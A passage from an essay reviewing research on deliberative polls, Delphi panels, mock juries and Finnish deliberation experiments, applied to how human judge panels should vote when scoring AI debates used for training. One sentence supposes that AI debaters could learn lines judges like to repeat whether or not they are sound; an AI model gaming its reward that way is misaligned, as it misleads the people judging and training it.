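Suppose a room held equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans with the average ratings in the table. Its overall average would rise from 5.7 to about 7.4 on the Trans-Pacific Partnership and fall from about 4.8 to 2.4 on the newborn bonds. On both issues, the two parties' average ratings would become more alike (homogenization) and the room's overall average would become more extreme (group polarization). Fishkin and colleagues call both results depolarization because they measure the distance between the parties.

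This doesn't make the changes suspect. If social pressure within each party had caused them, Democrats and Republicans should have moved apart, as liberals and conservatives did in Colorado. When people who start on opposite sides both come to like a trade agreement more, something they heard probably persuaded them. The evidence would be stronger if the parties had met separately, because in mixed groups they could influence each other. The party averages also pool about forty groups, so they can't show whether any one group moved further toward the side it had favoured.

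### Feelings toward opponents

Participants also rated each party on a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. In the control group, both ratings fell by less than a point. After the weekend, participants still felt far warmer toward their own party. Democrats rated theirs at about 74, and Republicans rated theirs at about 66.

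People with the most extreme policy views warmed the most toward the other side. Republicans who had given extreme answers to at least 16 of the 26 questions went from 5 to 29, though there were only ten of them. Fishkin and colleagues explain this with the contact hypothesis, which holds that prejudice falls when groups meet as equals, cooperate on a common goal and have an institution's support. They suggest that people with extreme views had previously had the least such contact with the other side.

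Luskin, Fishkin and others had found something similar in Northern Ireland, where Protestants and Catholics who took part in a deliberative poll came to see each other's community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. These changes matter to the case for conferring even when nobody can say which verdict is right. A judge who loses the vote on the health assistant may accept the result more easily if she thinks the winners listened to her, whereas a judge who voted alone knows only how many people voted the other way.

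### What people learned, and how long the changes lasted

Fishkin and colleagues report that participants in Dallas learned more about the policies they discussed. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) also tested whether participants went on learning, using follow-up surveys that asked which party controlled each house of Congress, a topic the weekend had not covered. Participants did no better just after the event than before it, but ten months later they did significantly better. The researchers took this as a sign that participants had begun following politics on their own.

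The changes in policy opinions mostly faded. The researchers averaged each person's answers to the 26 divisive questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' scores moved substantially over the weekend, but by July 2020 they had moved much of the way back. The remaining difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group.

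Fishkin replies that this doesn't matter when the purpose is to consult the public, just as a jury's verdict still stands if the jurors can't remember the evidence a year later. The organisers want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards people forget and go back to their usual friends and news sources. In this case they also lived through a bitter presidential campaign.

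The reply suits a panel whose verdict settles one case. It works less well when the verdict trains an AI system that people will use for years. The same judges might object to the health assistant's privacy rule ten months later, and the developers would have to decide whether to follow the judges' verdict or their current opinion. A defender of conferring can say that the judges formed their earlier opinion under better conditions. But they may also have thought of new objections since then, and the fact that their opinion has reverted doesn't show whether they did.

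Participants and the control group differed for longer in their voting behaviour. In October 2020, participants who intended to vote favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group favoured him by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a civic awakening. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group did and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth hearing.

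The gap is large enough to deserve some suspicion. The researchers checked whether different dropout rates had changed the make-up of the two groups, and found that they hadn't. They also traced part of the effect through a mediation analysis, which multiplies the effect of attending on some intermediate change by the effect of that change on the vote. Attending shifted people to the left over the weekend, and that shift raised their probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points. In a two-way race, that adds about 4 points to his lead, a small part of the 24-point difference. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both the intermediate change and the vote.

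### Deliberative polls online, and about AI

Gathering hundreds of people in a hotel is expensive, and Stanford researchers have built an online platform that runs the small groups by video without a human moderator. Participants join a queue and speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. The software prompts people who haven't spoken, intervenes when someone is abusive, and moves the group through the agenda. It also prompts the members to decide for themselves whether they have covered the arguments on both sides.

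*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by the same group of researchers, reports a 2021 test of the platform. A national sample of 962 people discussed climate and energy in 104 groups, and another 661 people formed a control group. Participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions. Republican support for many proposals rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more, though most Republicans remained wary of a firm 2050 deadline for ending the use of oil and gas. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other polls had rated human moderators.

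The researchers looked for the reasons behind these changes. Participants came to agree more with factual statements about climate change and to worry more about its effects. Those whose beliefs and worries changed most also changed their policy views most, and this link was stronger among participants than in the control group. All three changes happened between the same two surveys, so the analysis can't show that beliefs changed first. Still, the pattern fits the claim that people changed their minds for reasons. It also suggests how discussion could change a verdict on a contested value question without changing anyone's values. A judge who learns that many teenagers would stop asking about contraception may raise her rating of the privacy proposal while caring as much about parents as before.

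Organisers have recently used deliberative polls to ask the public about AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held one, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. Participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, including in workplaces, health care and housing.

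A month later, 503 people in the United States and India used the online platform to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, an announcement from the research centre that houses the lab, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture, provided the agent learned about it by asking them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has since reported a poll of 319 Americans on wearable AI devices, again with a control group.

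These polls ask people directly how AI should behave, with no AI debaters, but the questions are close to those a panel of judges would face. The Cosmos Institute essay goes further and proposes deliberative polls as a standard for AI systems themselves. Under that standard, when a conversation with an AI system changes a person's opinions, the change should resemble the one a deliberative poll on the same topic would have produced.

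### Who attends, and who sets the terms

Inviting people at random doesn't produce a random sample if only certain kinds of people accept. Participants in America in One Room gave up a long weekend and travelled to Dallas, while the control group only had to fill in questionnaires. Those who went may have been unusually curious or willing to change their minds.

Fishkin and colleagues answer that the two groups looked much alike beforehand. They didn't differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and about as many in each group thought that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons or were thinking clearly. This addresses the most obvious form of the worry, although the groups did differ on the other two knowledge questions, and a survey can't measure everything that might lead someone to accept an invitation. The sample was also limited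 by design to registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in the discussions of immigration, though many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and spoke about them.

Any panel of judges has a self-selection problem, because even judges who vote alone must agree to serve. Conferring makes it worse by putting off people who would happily read a transcript but dislike arguing with strangers.

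Critics can also object that organisers steer the result, since organisers choose the proposals, commission the briefing, pick the experts and train the moderators. Over 90 percent of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, and the figure was as high among Republicans as among Democrats. This suggests that moderators didn't apply crude pressure, but participants wouldn't notice subtle steering, or that a briefing had left out an argument they had never heard.

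The direction of the changes is better evidence. Participants in Dallas moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. Organisers with a simple political bias would have had trouble producing both. In the climate poll, by contrast, almost every change was toward stronger action. Balanced information may favour stronger action, or the briefing may have leaned that way. A control group can't settle which, because it shows only that the event as a whole changed people's minds.

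The poll on AI agents illustrates the worry. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part as partners, and several of them sell or build such agents. Academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials. In an AI debate, the debaters provide much of the information that a briefing otherwise would, and each has a reason to supply whatever its opponent leaves out. This reduces the organisers' influence over the arguments, but they still word the question and, if the judges confer, instruct the moderator.

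### Saying what the organisers hope to hear

After a friendly weekend devoted to mutual respect, participants may guess that the organisers want warmer feelings and more moderate opinions. A private survey hides their answers from one another but not from the researchers. Comparing participants with a control group doesn't correct for this, since the control group never attended the event that might create the expectation.

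The thermometer ratings are most exposed to this objection, because anyone could guess which answer would please. A wish to please less easily explains why a Democrat would turn against bonds for newborns, or why both parties would warm to the same trade agreement. The later voting results are also slight evidence against the objection, since the same relationships held among participants whom the researchers could match to public records of who had voted. Those records don't show which candidate a person chose, however, and the policy opinions could have faded either because real changes wore off or because people saw no reason to repeat polite answers.

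An AI debate panel could reduce the problem by using a moderator who doesn't praise agreement and by telling judges that keeping their first rating is as useful as changing it.

### Cost, and the people outside the room

If each of the five subjects in Dallas had one group discussion and one session with experts, every participant spent about fifteen hours deliberating. That comes to nearly 8,000 hours for the whole sample, or about 167 hours for each of the 47 proposals, not counting flights, hotels and the work of preparing the briefing. Each participant still had only about nineteen minutes per proposal. Developers who train AI with debate may need verdicts on thousands of debates, and they couldn't hold a deliberative poll for each.

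The online platform needs no travel or human moderators, and in principle it can handle any number of groups at once, but participants still have to give their time. Developers could save deliberation for a small set of important questions and let judges vote alone on the rest. They could also use the deliberated verdicts to train the kind of predictive model that Irving and colleagues suggest, though any mistake in the briefing or the moderation would carry over into the model.

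The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if deliberation changes the opinions of a few hundred people, it also makes them less like everyone else. Most of the public never heard the arguments, many will disagree with the result, and they may not feel that the participants represented them. Cheaper technology only partly solves this problem. Fishkin and his colleagues reply that the sample shows what the whole public, including those who stayed at home, would think under good conditions. They also hope to bring far more people into the discussions.

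For AI debate, Lafont's objection concerns the people who will use the system. Suppose the public favours privacy by 60 to 40, but a panel that has deliberated well favours the parents by 60 to 40. A health assistant trained on the panel's verdict would then act against the opinion of most of its users and follow one they might hold if they had spent a weekend deliberating. Fishkin's case for conferring requires developers to accept this and, if a user objects, to be able to explain which arguments changed the panel's mind.

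## The case for voting both before and after discussion

Fishkin's case for conferring requires developers to be able to explain which arguments changed a panel's mind, which they can't do without knowing what the judges thought beforehand. A ballot taken before the discussion records this, and it also provides the independent vote that Sunstein's argument supports. Judges can still confer after voting alone, but the independent vote has to come first because they can't find out later what they would have thought without the discussion.

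### The Delphi method and its relatives

Forecasters have been asking panels the same question more than once since 1951, when researchers at the RAND Corporation asked experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output to a given level. Their procedure, the Delphi method, lets experts share what they know without meeting. As Rowe and Wright (2001) describe it in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a facilitator sends out a questionnaire, which each member answers alone and anonymously. The facilitator then sends the panel the median answer and the range that covers the middle half of the answers. Members whose answers fall outside that range may have to give their reasons, which the others read without learning who wrote them. Everyone then answers again. This repeats until the answers change little, usually within three rounds, and the facilitator averages the final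 answers.

Members can settle on their answers without agreeing. Rowe and Wright think it is a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus when members have fundamental reasons for their different answers. Judges of a contested value question may often have such reasons.

In the nominal group technique, which Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed at the University of Wisconsin, the members meet in one room and write down their judgments in silence. Each member then presents a judgment while the others hold their comments. A discussion follows, with a leader who keeps it on the subject and stops anyone from dominating. Finally, the members reconsider their judgments in private, and the organisers average the results.

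Estimate–talk–estimate is the same idea with fewer rules. Members answer privately, talk, and answer privately again. Rowe and Wright treat it as another name for the nominal group technique, while OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook, classes it as a variation on Delphi. A panel that votes, confers and votes again follows this procedure, with verdicts in place of estimates.

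### How well these procedures work on factual questions

Rowe and Wright counted the published experiments. In twelve studies, Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of answers from people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. Only five of the twelve favorable studies reported a significant improvement, and the other seven gave weaker or conditional support. Delphi panels also did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one.

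Seaver (1978) noted in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* that in RAND's own comparison with face-to-face groups, Delphi gave the better answer on only 13 of 20 questions. Members' answers also converged much more than they improved in accuracy, so organisers shouldn't take closer agreement on a second ballot as a sign that it is better than the first.

One experiment Seaver describes comes close to directly testing the effect of a first ballot. In 1973 David Gustafson and colleagues asked people to judge how much more likely someone of a given height was to be a man than a woman, or the reverse. Some groups used the nominal group technique, in which members wrote down an answer, talked, and then answered privately. Other groups skipped only the first written answer. The nominal groups were the most accurate of all the groups tested, and the Delphi groups were the least. Later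 experiments didn't find such clear differences. Gough found a small advantage for nominal groups on general-knowledge questions in 1975, and Fischer found almost no difference between the methods when groups predicted students' college grades from their school records.

Seaver then ran his own comparison with ten groups of four people, most of them graduate students. They answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. Each group worked under five arrangements: no contact, Delphi, an exchange of reasons without open discussion, the nominal group technique, and discussion until everyone agreed. When Seaver averaged the members' answers, the probability assigned to the correct answer rose from 0.55 before contact to 0.61 after it. But the groups became less well calibrated: their stated probabilities matched their rate of correct answers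 less closely. On a score that combined both qualities, a simple average of the first answers did about as well as any later result, and the type of contact made little difference.

In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) had 227 students in 44 groups estimate ten percentages. For example, students estimated the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1 percent in 1900. The average error was 5.62 percentage points with Delphi, 5.92 with nominal groups, 7.07 with prediction markets (in which members bet on the answer) and 7.21 with ordinary meetings. These differences were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than an average of members' first answers, but nominal groups were not. Participants preferred talking and gave nominal groups the best ratings on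 seven of eight measures.

On factual questions, a second answer is often slightly better than the first, and sometimes no better. Graefe and Armstrong expect group pressure to be much higher, and open meetings to do worse, when a task involves values and emotions. If they are right, a panel judging the health assistant needs private ballots more than students guessing percentages do.

### What the totals leave out

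Voting twice is most useful if the organisers link each judge's first vote to their second. Suppose a panel of 15 votes 9–6 for the privacy proposal, confers, and then votes 11–4 for it. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| First vote → second vote | Few judges switch | Many judges switch |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy → privacy | 9 | 6 |
| Parents → privacy | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy → parents | 0 | 3 |
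| Parents → parents | 4 | 1 |

In one case, two judges joined the majority and no one else switched. In the other, five judges joined the majority and three left it. Both cases add two votes to the majority, and the same totals could also result from four, six or ten judges switching sides.

If only two judges changed their votes, both to the side that was already ahead, the organisers should suspect conformity or a one-sided pool of arguments. If eight of the 15 changed their votes, some in each direction, each side's arguments persuaded somebody. But most of the panel also held its opinions loosely, so another hour of discussion might have produced a different result.

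Many people can switch sides while the vote totals stay almost the same. In Seaver's experiment, groups split 3–1 on a question 378 times before they exchanged views. Afterwards, the lone member switched to the other answer 47.9 percent of the time, and each member of the majority did so 15.3 percent of the time. Because the majority had three times as many people, that meant about 181 switches toward the majority's answer and 173 away from it, so the totals across all these groups barely changed.

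Individual voting records still don't show why a judge switched. She may have heard a good argument, or she may have changed her mind just by thinking again. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who revised their forecasts without any feedback made larger changes than those who had read other members' reasons. So the organisers need some panels that vote twice without talking in between, like the control group in a deliberative poll. They can also ask each judge who switches which argument persuaded her. People don't always know what changed their minds, but if five judges independently name the same argument, developers can cite it to a user who objects.

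### Whether a first vote spoils the discussion

The main objection to voting both before and after discussion is that a judge who has already voted may defend her vote instead of listening. Some of the evidence for this comes from juries.

Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington studied 69 twelve-person mock juries, recruited from real jury pools in Massachusetts, for their book *Inside the Jury* (1983). The jurors watched a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial, then deliberated over whether to acquit or convict of one of three degrees of homicide. A third of the juries had to be unanimous, a third needed ten votes, and a third needed eight (design described in Saltzburg 1985, *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*).

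Hastie and colleagues found that 28 percent of the juries voted as soon as they sat down, 35 percent voted only after discussing the evidence at length, and the rest did something in between. Juries that voted early tended to split into factions and argue for their verdicts. Those that waited were more united in first reviewing the evidence, and they turned to the verdicts later. An organiser who wants judges to examine the debate together would prefer the second kind of discussion.

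But this is weaker evidence against a first ballot than it looks, because every juror had filled in a private questionnaire before deliberating, giving a preferred verdict, a second choice and a degree of certainty. The juries that reviewed the evidence first had therefore also taken a first ballot, and they still reviewed the evidence together. The early-voting juries differed in that they also voted early in the jury room, where a vote can sort people into sides. Juries also chose when to hold that vote, and those that needed only eight or ten votes for a verdict tended to hold it sooner. Early voting may have caused the factions, or jurors who already disagreed sharply may have wanted to vote at once.

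A private opinion can still do harm. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports experiments by Carlson and Russo in which 126 students read documents from a civil case and 122 others read documents from a criminal case. As they read, the students noted which side each piece of evidence supported and which verdict they favoured. Their tentative leanings biased how they saw the evidence that came next. A judge who leans toward privacy might likewise underrate a story from a parent on the panel. But she'd probably have that leaning whether or not she wrote it down, because she has just read a debate. Both groups of students recorded their leanings, so comparing them can't show whether recording makes the bias worse.

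Voting first doesn't stop people from changing their minds, since Seaver's participants switched answers about one time in five after writing them down. But they were answering general-knowledge questions, and few people are attached to their guesses on such questions. A judge who has already voted in favour of parental authority may find it harder to switch. Organisers could measure the effect by randomly choosing half of their panels to skip the first ballot. If both halves ended with similar votes, the first ballot would be harmless. If the panels that voted first changed their views less, the organisers would have to decide whether the information from the first ballot justified that effect.

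### Secret ballots and shown ballots

Organisers can lower the risk by keeping the first ballot secret. In *The effects of jury size and polling method*, Kerr and MacCoun (1985) had 612 undergraduates judge nine armed-robbery cases in mock juries of three, six or twelve. Some juries voted by secret written ballot and others by a show of hands. In close cases, juries of the usual sizes were less likely to hang (fail to reach a verdict) when they voted secretly. A likely reason is that jurors who vote secretly can change their minds without looking inconsistent.

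*Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013), a blog post for trial lawyers, seems to point the other way. It reports that Nicole Waters and Valerie Hans found real juries were more likely to include dissenters if they had used secret ballots. Juries usually choose their own voting method, so those that expect disagreement may be more likely to choose secrecy. Or secrecy may make dissent easier both to express and to give up. Organisers of a debate panel should welcome both effects of secrecy, because they want each vote to reflect what the judge thinks at that moment.

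Two findings give reasons not to announce the result of the first vote before the discussion, even if the ballot is secret. Teger and Pruitt found that people shift their positions merely from seeing those of others. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared people who saw the group's average, people who read the other members' reasons, and people who got no feedback. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts least but improved most in accuracy. Each judge could therefore write a sentence or two of reasons with her first vote, and the organisers could read these out without names and keep the count to themselves.

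The drawback is that a judge in the minority doesn't know how many others agree with her, and Asch's experiments showed that a single ally makes it much easier to resist a majority. But if another judge's written reason supports her side, she learns that she isn't alone, and the majority still doesn't learn how large it is.

### Moderators, anonymity and the pressure to agree

Once the discussion starts, the most fluent judge may dominate it. Rowe and Wright suspect this is why nominal groups don't reliably beat Delphi panels, even though only nominal groups let members explain themselves at length. A leader can limit the problem, and having the judges exchange views in writing removes most of it. Written exchange is also easier to arrange, since the judges don't have to be free at the same time.

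Seaver points out that anonymity also prevents members from taking account of who is speaking, which sometimes matters. The judges would want to know whether a claim about how clinics handle confidentiality comes from a nurse or from someone guessing. But if they knew who was speaking, they might also defer to a senior doctor's opinion about what parents deserve to know, where medical training gives him no special authority. As a compromise, judges could state their relevant experience next to factual claims and leave their arguments about values unsigned.

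Organisers also have to decide whether the panel must agree. In Seaver's experiment, the spread of members' individual answers shrank by 25 percent after Delphi and 27 percent after the nominal group technique, but by 53 percent when the group had to reach a consensus. Some of that agreement may not reflect what members really think. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans asked nearly 3,500 jurors from real felony trials how they would have voted as a one-person jury, and more than a third said they would have voted differently.

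Still, requiring agreement has some advantages. In Hastie and colleagues' study, juries that had to be unanimous deliberated for 138 minutes on average, compared with 75 minutes for juries that needed eight votes. Members of small factions were also more likely to speak when the others needed their votes. Organisers may be able to get some of this benefit without the pressure to agree. Saltzburg drafted an instruction for jurors to hear everyone before stopping, even if they already have enough votes. A panel could also start with the reasons the fewest judges gave. Or it could seek agreement during the discussion and drop the requirement afterwards, as Joaquin Navajas and colleagues did when they had small groups agree on answers before each member answered again alone.

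### Which ballot should count

The argument for counting the first ballot is that no other judge has influenced it. Elster, in *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries*, observes that a legal system could secure the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires by banning deliberation and making votes secret, as classical Athens did and Brazil does today. The theorem helps little on a contested value question, where no verdict is correct, but independence also matters for sampling. Fifteen randomly chosen judges who vote alone provide fifteen independent samples of public opinion. After an hour's discussion, their votes are no longer independent, and Lafont's objection to deliberative polls applies to them too.

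If the first vote decides the verdict, the discussion can still supply reasons for developers to study, but judges may not put much effort into it because they know it can't affect the result. It would also be awkward if a panel voted 8–7 for privacy, conferred, and then voted 10–5 for the parents, because the official verdict would still favor privacy even though two thirds of the judges now rejected it.

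If the second ballot counts, a judge who skimmed a rebuttal and learned from the others what it said can correct a mistake that the first ballot would preserve. Organisers of deliberative polls likewise treat the later survey as the considered opinion. However, any conformity or one-sided argument in the discussion also affects the verdict. If the verdicts are used to train AI debaters, the debaters might also learn to produce lines that judges like to repeat to one another, whether or not those lines are sound.

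The remaining option is to publish both ballots and follow a rule for when they differ. The organisers have to fix the rule before anyone votes, because otherwise they could pick the ballot they liked. If the same side wins both ballots, that side could win the debate, and the first ballot's margin could set the size of the reward. In the 15-judge example, the first ballot's 9–6 gives a reward of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the second ballot's 11–4 would give 0.47. The first margin is safer to use because group polarization may have widened the second.

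When the two ballots have different winners, the organisers could call the debate a draw, so that neither AI system earns a reward. That makes sense if an 8–7 vote becomes 7–8, since a single judge can cause that change. But draws waste expensive debates, and a large reversal deserves more attention. If 9–6 for privacy becomes 10–5 for the parents, the organisers could give a second panel the debate and the reasons that the first panel's judges gave for switching, then have its members vote without conferring. If the second panel also sides with the parents, those reasons probably persuade people who took no part in the first discussion. If it sides with privacy, the reversal probably had more to do with that particular discussion, and the organisers could reasonably keep the original verdict.

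## What decides whether a group polarizes or moderates

Two ballots can show that discussion changed a panel's vote, but organisers deciding whether to let judges confer need some idea beforehand of which way it is likely to move. The like-minded groups in Colorado moved further toward the side they already favoured, while Democrats and Republicans in America in One Room mostly moved closer together. The two events differed in who sat together, and such studies also differ in whether a moderator runs the discussion, what people read beforehand, whether they must agree on an answer, and the topic. Researchers also measure different things. Sunstein asks whether a group's average moves toward the nearer end of the scale, whereas Fishkin and colleagues measured the distance between two parties.

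### Sunstein's measure applied to 21 deliberative polls

The most direct test applies Sunstein's measure to Fishkin's groups. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022), which Fishkin co-authored, re-examines 21 deliberative polls held between 1994 and 2009 on subjects including crime, the British monarchy and electricity supply. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups of about 15 people each. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

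For each pair, the researchers calculated three numbers from the surveys before and after the event:

- Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation of the members' answers (the square root of the variance).
- Polarization is the change in the group's average, with moderation counted as negative.
- Domination is also the change in the group's average, but movement toward the advantaged members' starting view counts as positive. The researchers calculated it separately for men, for people with above-median education, for people with above-median income, and for people with all three advantages.

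For example, the panel that rated the privacy proposal 6, 6, 7, 8 and 3 scores +1.2 for polarization and +0.92 for homogenization after the discussion that raised its average from 6.0 to 7.2. After the discussion that lowered its average to 5.4, it scores −0.6 for polarization and +0.47 for homogenization.

The real groups changed much less than that on average. The table converts the results to the judges' 0–10 scale.

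| | Share of pairs that moved this way | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | +0.13 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.22 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | +0.08 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.13 |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.00 |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | 46.6% | −0.15 |

Slightly fewer than half of the groups polarized, but the share should be well above half if discussion reliably pushed groups toward extremes. The average group moderated, but only by about as much as if five of twenty members had each lowered their rating by one point. Luskin and colleagues conclude that the polls did not routinely or strongly produce any of the three distortions, only faint homogenization and moderation.

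In the domination figures, less educated members moved 0.23 points toward the better educated, who moved 0.57 points toward them. The senior doctor who leads a discussion of confidentiality therefore probably wouldn't dominate it because of education alone. But the calculation only detects influence associated with sex, education or income. It would miss a panel that followed its most confident member if confidence were unrelated to those traits.

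The groups did move, although their average shift was near zero. Individual participants changed their answers by about 2 points on average, and the typical group's average moved by about 0.9 points in one direction or the other. Together, these figures imply that the groups that polarized moved by roughly 0.8 points and the groups that moderated by roughly 1 point.

If the verdict sets a reward, a one-point shift in a panel's average of 6 could double the privacy side's reward or eliminate it. Over thousands of training debates, shifts in opposite directions may largely cancel out, but they can't when a developer holds a single debate to settle the health assistant's privacy rule.

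### Why good discussion might push groups both ways

Luskin and colleagues had expected roughly this result. They think discussion changes opinions partly through social dynamics, such as seeking approval or giving way to people who speak well, which should produce homogenization, polarization and domination. They think it also gets people to weigh the merits, which should bring each person closer to what they call a full-consideration attitude, the view she would hold with unlimited information and time to think.

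A person's full-consideration attitude could lie on either side of their present opinion, though nobody can observe it. Suppose one panel rates the privacy proposal 8 because its members have mostly heard from people who agree with them, and full consideration would bring them down to 6. A good discussion might get them halfway, to 7, which counts as moderation. Another panel starts at 5.5 because its members have never thought about the question and chose answers near the middle. Full consideration would take them to 7.5, so getting halfway would put them at 6.5, which counts as polarization.

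One-sided news, like-minded neighbours and social inequality push opinions away from the middle, while inattention keeps them near it. Luskin and colleagues saw no strong reason to think either effect was much larger than the other, so they expected about half the groups to polarize, or slightly fewer in a period of strong party feeling.

The results fit this account, but they also fit others. The figures would also have been near zero if each group's average had followed whoever talked most, and talkative people were equally common on both sides. They could also be near zero because groups that leaned heavily one way polarized while evenly split groups moderated. The figures are strong evidence against the claim that discussion usually polarizes any group with a lean, but much weaker evidence that participants reasoned well.

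Social pressure may also play a part. Groups whose members moved closer to agreement also tended to move toward the nearer extreme, with a modest correlation of 0.36. Conformity could produce that pattern, but so could the scale, since members of a group that averages 9 out of 10 have little room to differ.

### What regression to the mean contributes

Some of the slight moderation may be regression to the mean. People answer the same survey question a little differently from one day to the next, so a group's first average is partly chance, and its second will tend to be closer to its usual average.

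Among groups that clearly lean one way, the luck mostly cancels out, because some start too high and drop back while others start too low and rise. But near the midpoint, luck can put a group on the wrong side. A group whose usual average is 5.2 might score 4.8 on the first survey. When it returns to 5.2, the calculation records a move away from the nearer extreme, although nobody has changed their mind.

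A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each person's answers vary around her usual answer with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of a 15-person group then has a standard deviation of about 0.39. If no one's real opinion changed, groups whose usual average was exactly 5 would appear to moderate by 0.31 points on average, groups at 5.5 by 0.13, and groups at 6 by 0.01.

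The polls showed moderation of 0.22 points. Regression to the mean could easily explain part of this, but it could explain all of it only if a great many groups started very close to the middle. Luskin and colleagues tested their averages against zero instead of comparing them with people who answered both surveys without attending, which would have accounted for regression. Still, regression is too small to hide much polarization. Even if every group had started at 5, correcting for it would leave an average shift of only 0.09 points toward the extremes.

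A five-person panel is more susceptible to this effect because its average depends on fewer people. On the same assumptions, a panel with a usual average of 5.5 would appear to moderate by 0.4 points even if its members did not confer. This is another reason to include some panels that vote twice without talking.

### Like-minded and mixed groups in Finland

Deliberative polls seat people at random, so they alone can't show how much of the result comes from mixing people who disagree. In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) kept the other features of a deliberative event and changed who sat together.

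The researchers sent a survey about immigration to 12,000 adults in and around the Finnish city of Turku. They used fourteen questions to score each person from 0 to 14, with higher scores for more permissive views. To get two clearly opposed camps, they left out people near the middle. In spring 2012, 207 people came to a one-day event. The researchers randomly assigned the members of each camp to like-minded or mixed groups, which produced ten permissive groups, five restrictive groups, and eleven mixed groups with four people from each camp.

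Everyone heard a short factual briefing. The groups then talked for about three and a quarter hours with a trained moderator, who read out rules about respecting other people's opinions, giving reasons and staying open to other views. The moderator stepped in if someone dominated, withdrew or became abusive.

Groups of only restrictive people became more permissive by 0.67 points, so like-minded discussion doesn't always polarize. Restrictive people in mixed groups moved much further in the same direction, from 4.33 to 6.12. Permissive people who sat together became slightly more permissive, though this change was barely significant, and permissive people in mixed groups didn't change on average.

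Sitting with opponents therefore moved restrictive participants about 1.1 points more than sitting with allies did. Regression to the mean can't explain this difference. People chosen for their low scores would probably score a little higher the next time, but this would happen equally in both kinds of group. Regression would also have lowered the permissive participants' scores, but those stayed the same or rose.

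It is harder to say why restrictive people became more permissive even when they talked only with each other. The briefing may have corrected mistaken beliefs about immigration, and the rules may have led people to raise arguments against their own side. Some may also have felt awkward about seeming intolerant in front of researchers. In addition, of the restrictive people on the final list, the 86 who took part held significantly milder views than the 97 who stayed away.

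Choosing a certain kind of judge may not prevent polarization. In a Finnish deliberation experiment on immigration, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017, *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*) found no difference in socioeconomic, cognitive or emotional profiles between participants whose opinions became more extreme and those whose opinions became more moderate. They also object to treating moderation as the good outcome and polarization as the suspicious one.

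### One discussion, two labels

Whether the Finnish results count as polarization depends on the measure, as it did for the Dallas results on the trade agreement. Suppose the four permissive members of a mixed group averaged 10 both before and after discussion, while the four restrictive members moved from 4.33 to 6.12. The two camps are closer together, which is why Grönlund and colleagues describe the restrictive members' movement as depolarization. But the whole group's average rose from 7.2 to 8.1, further from the scale's midpoint of 7, so the group polarized by Sunstein's definition and by the one Luskin and colleagues used.

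The labels can also mislead in the other direction. Luskin and colleagues point out that a group whose average goes from 6 to 1 counts as moderating, because it moved away from the end of the scale it started closer to, even though its final opinion is far more extreme.

So the two bodies of research disagree partly about what "polarization" means. For a panel of judges, the group's average matters most, because it determines the verdict and perhaps the reward. Organisers who read that a discussion method "reduces polarization" should check whether the researchers measured the average.

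### Rules and a moderator in like-minded groups

Another Finnish experiment kept people in like-minded groups but changed how they talked. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) tested whether norms of good deliberation could counteract such groups' tendency to become more extreme. In *Samtal om svenskan*, a Swedish-language article by the same team, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) appear to describe the same experiment.

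Participants discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland, where a minority speaks it. The researchers sorted them into camps by their initial opinion, and in each camp some people had rules and a moderator while others had neither. Those who had neither tended to polarize. Rules and a moderator reduced this tendency and could prevent opinions from becoming more extreme.

This result explains much of the conflict between the two bodies of research. All the participants sat with people who agreed with them, so mixing people with different views can't account for the difference. The result also makes the restrictive groups in Turku less puzzling, since they had rules and moderators too. But the experiment changed the rules and the moderator together, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. This matters to organisers because rules cost nothing if a panel reads them on a card,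 while moderators for thousands of debates would be expensive.

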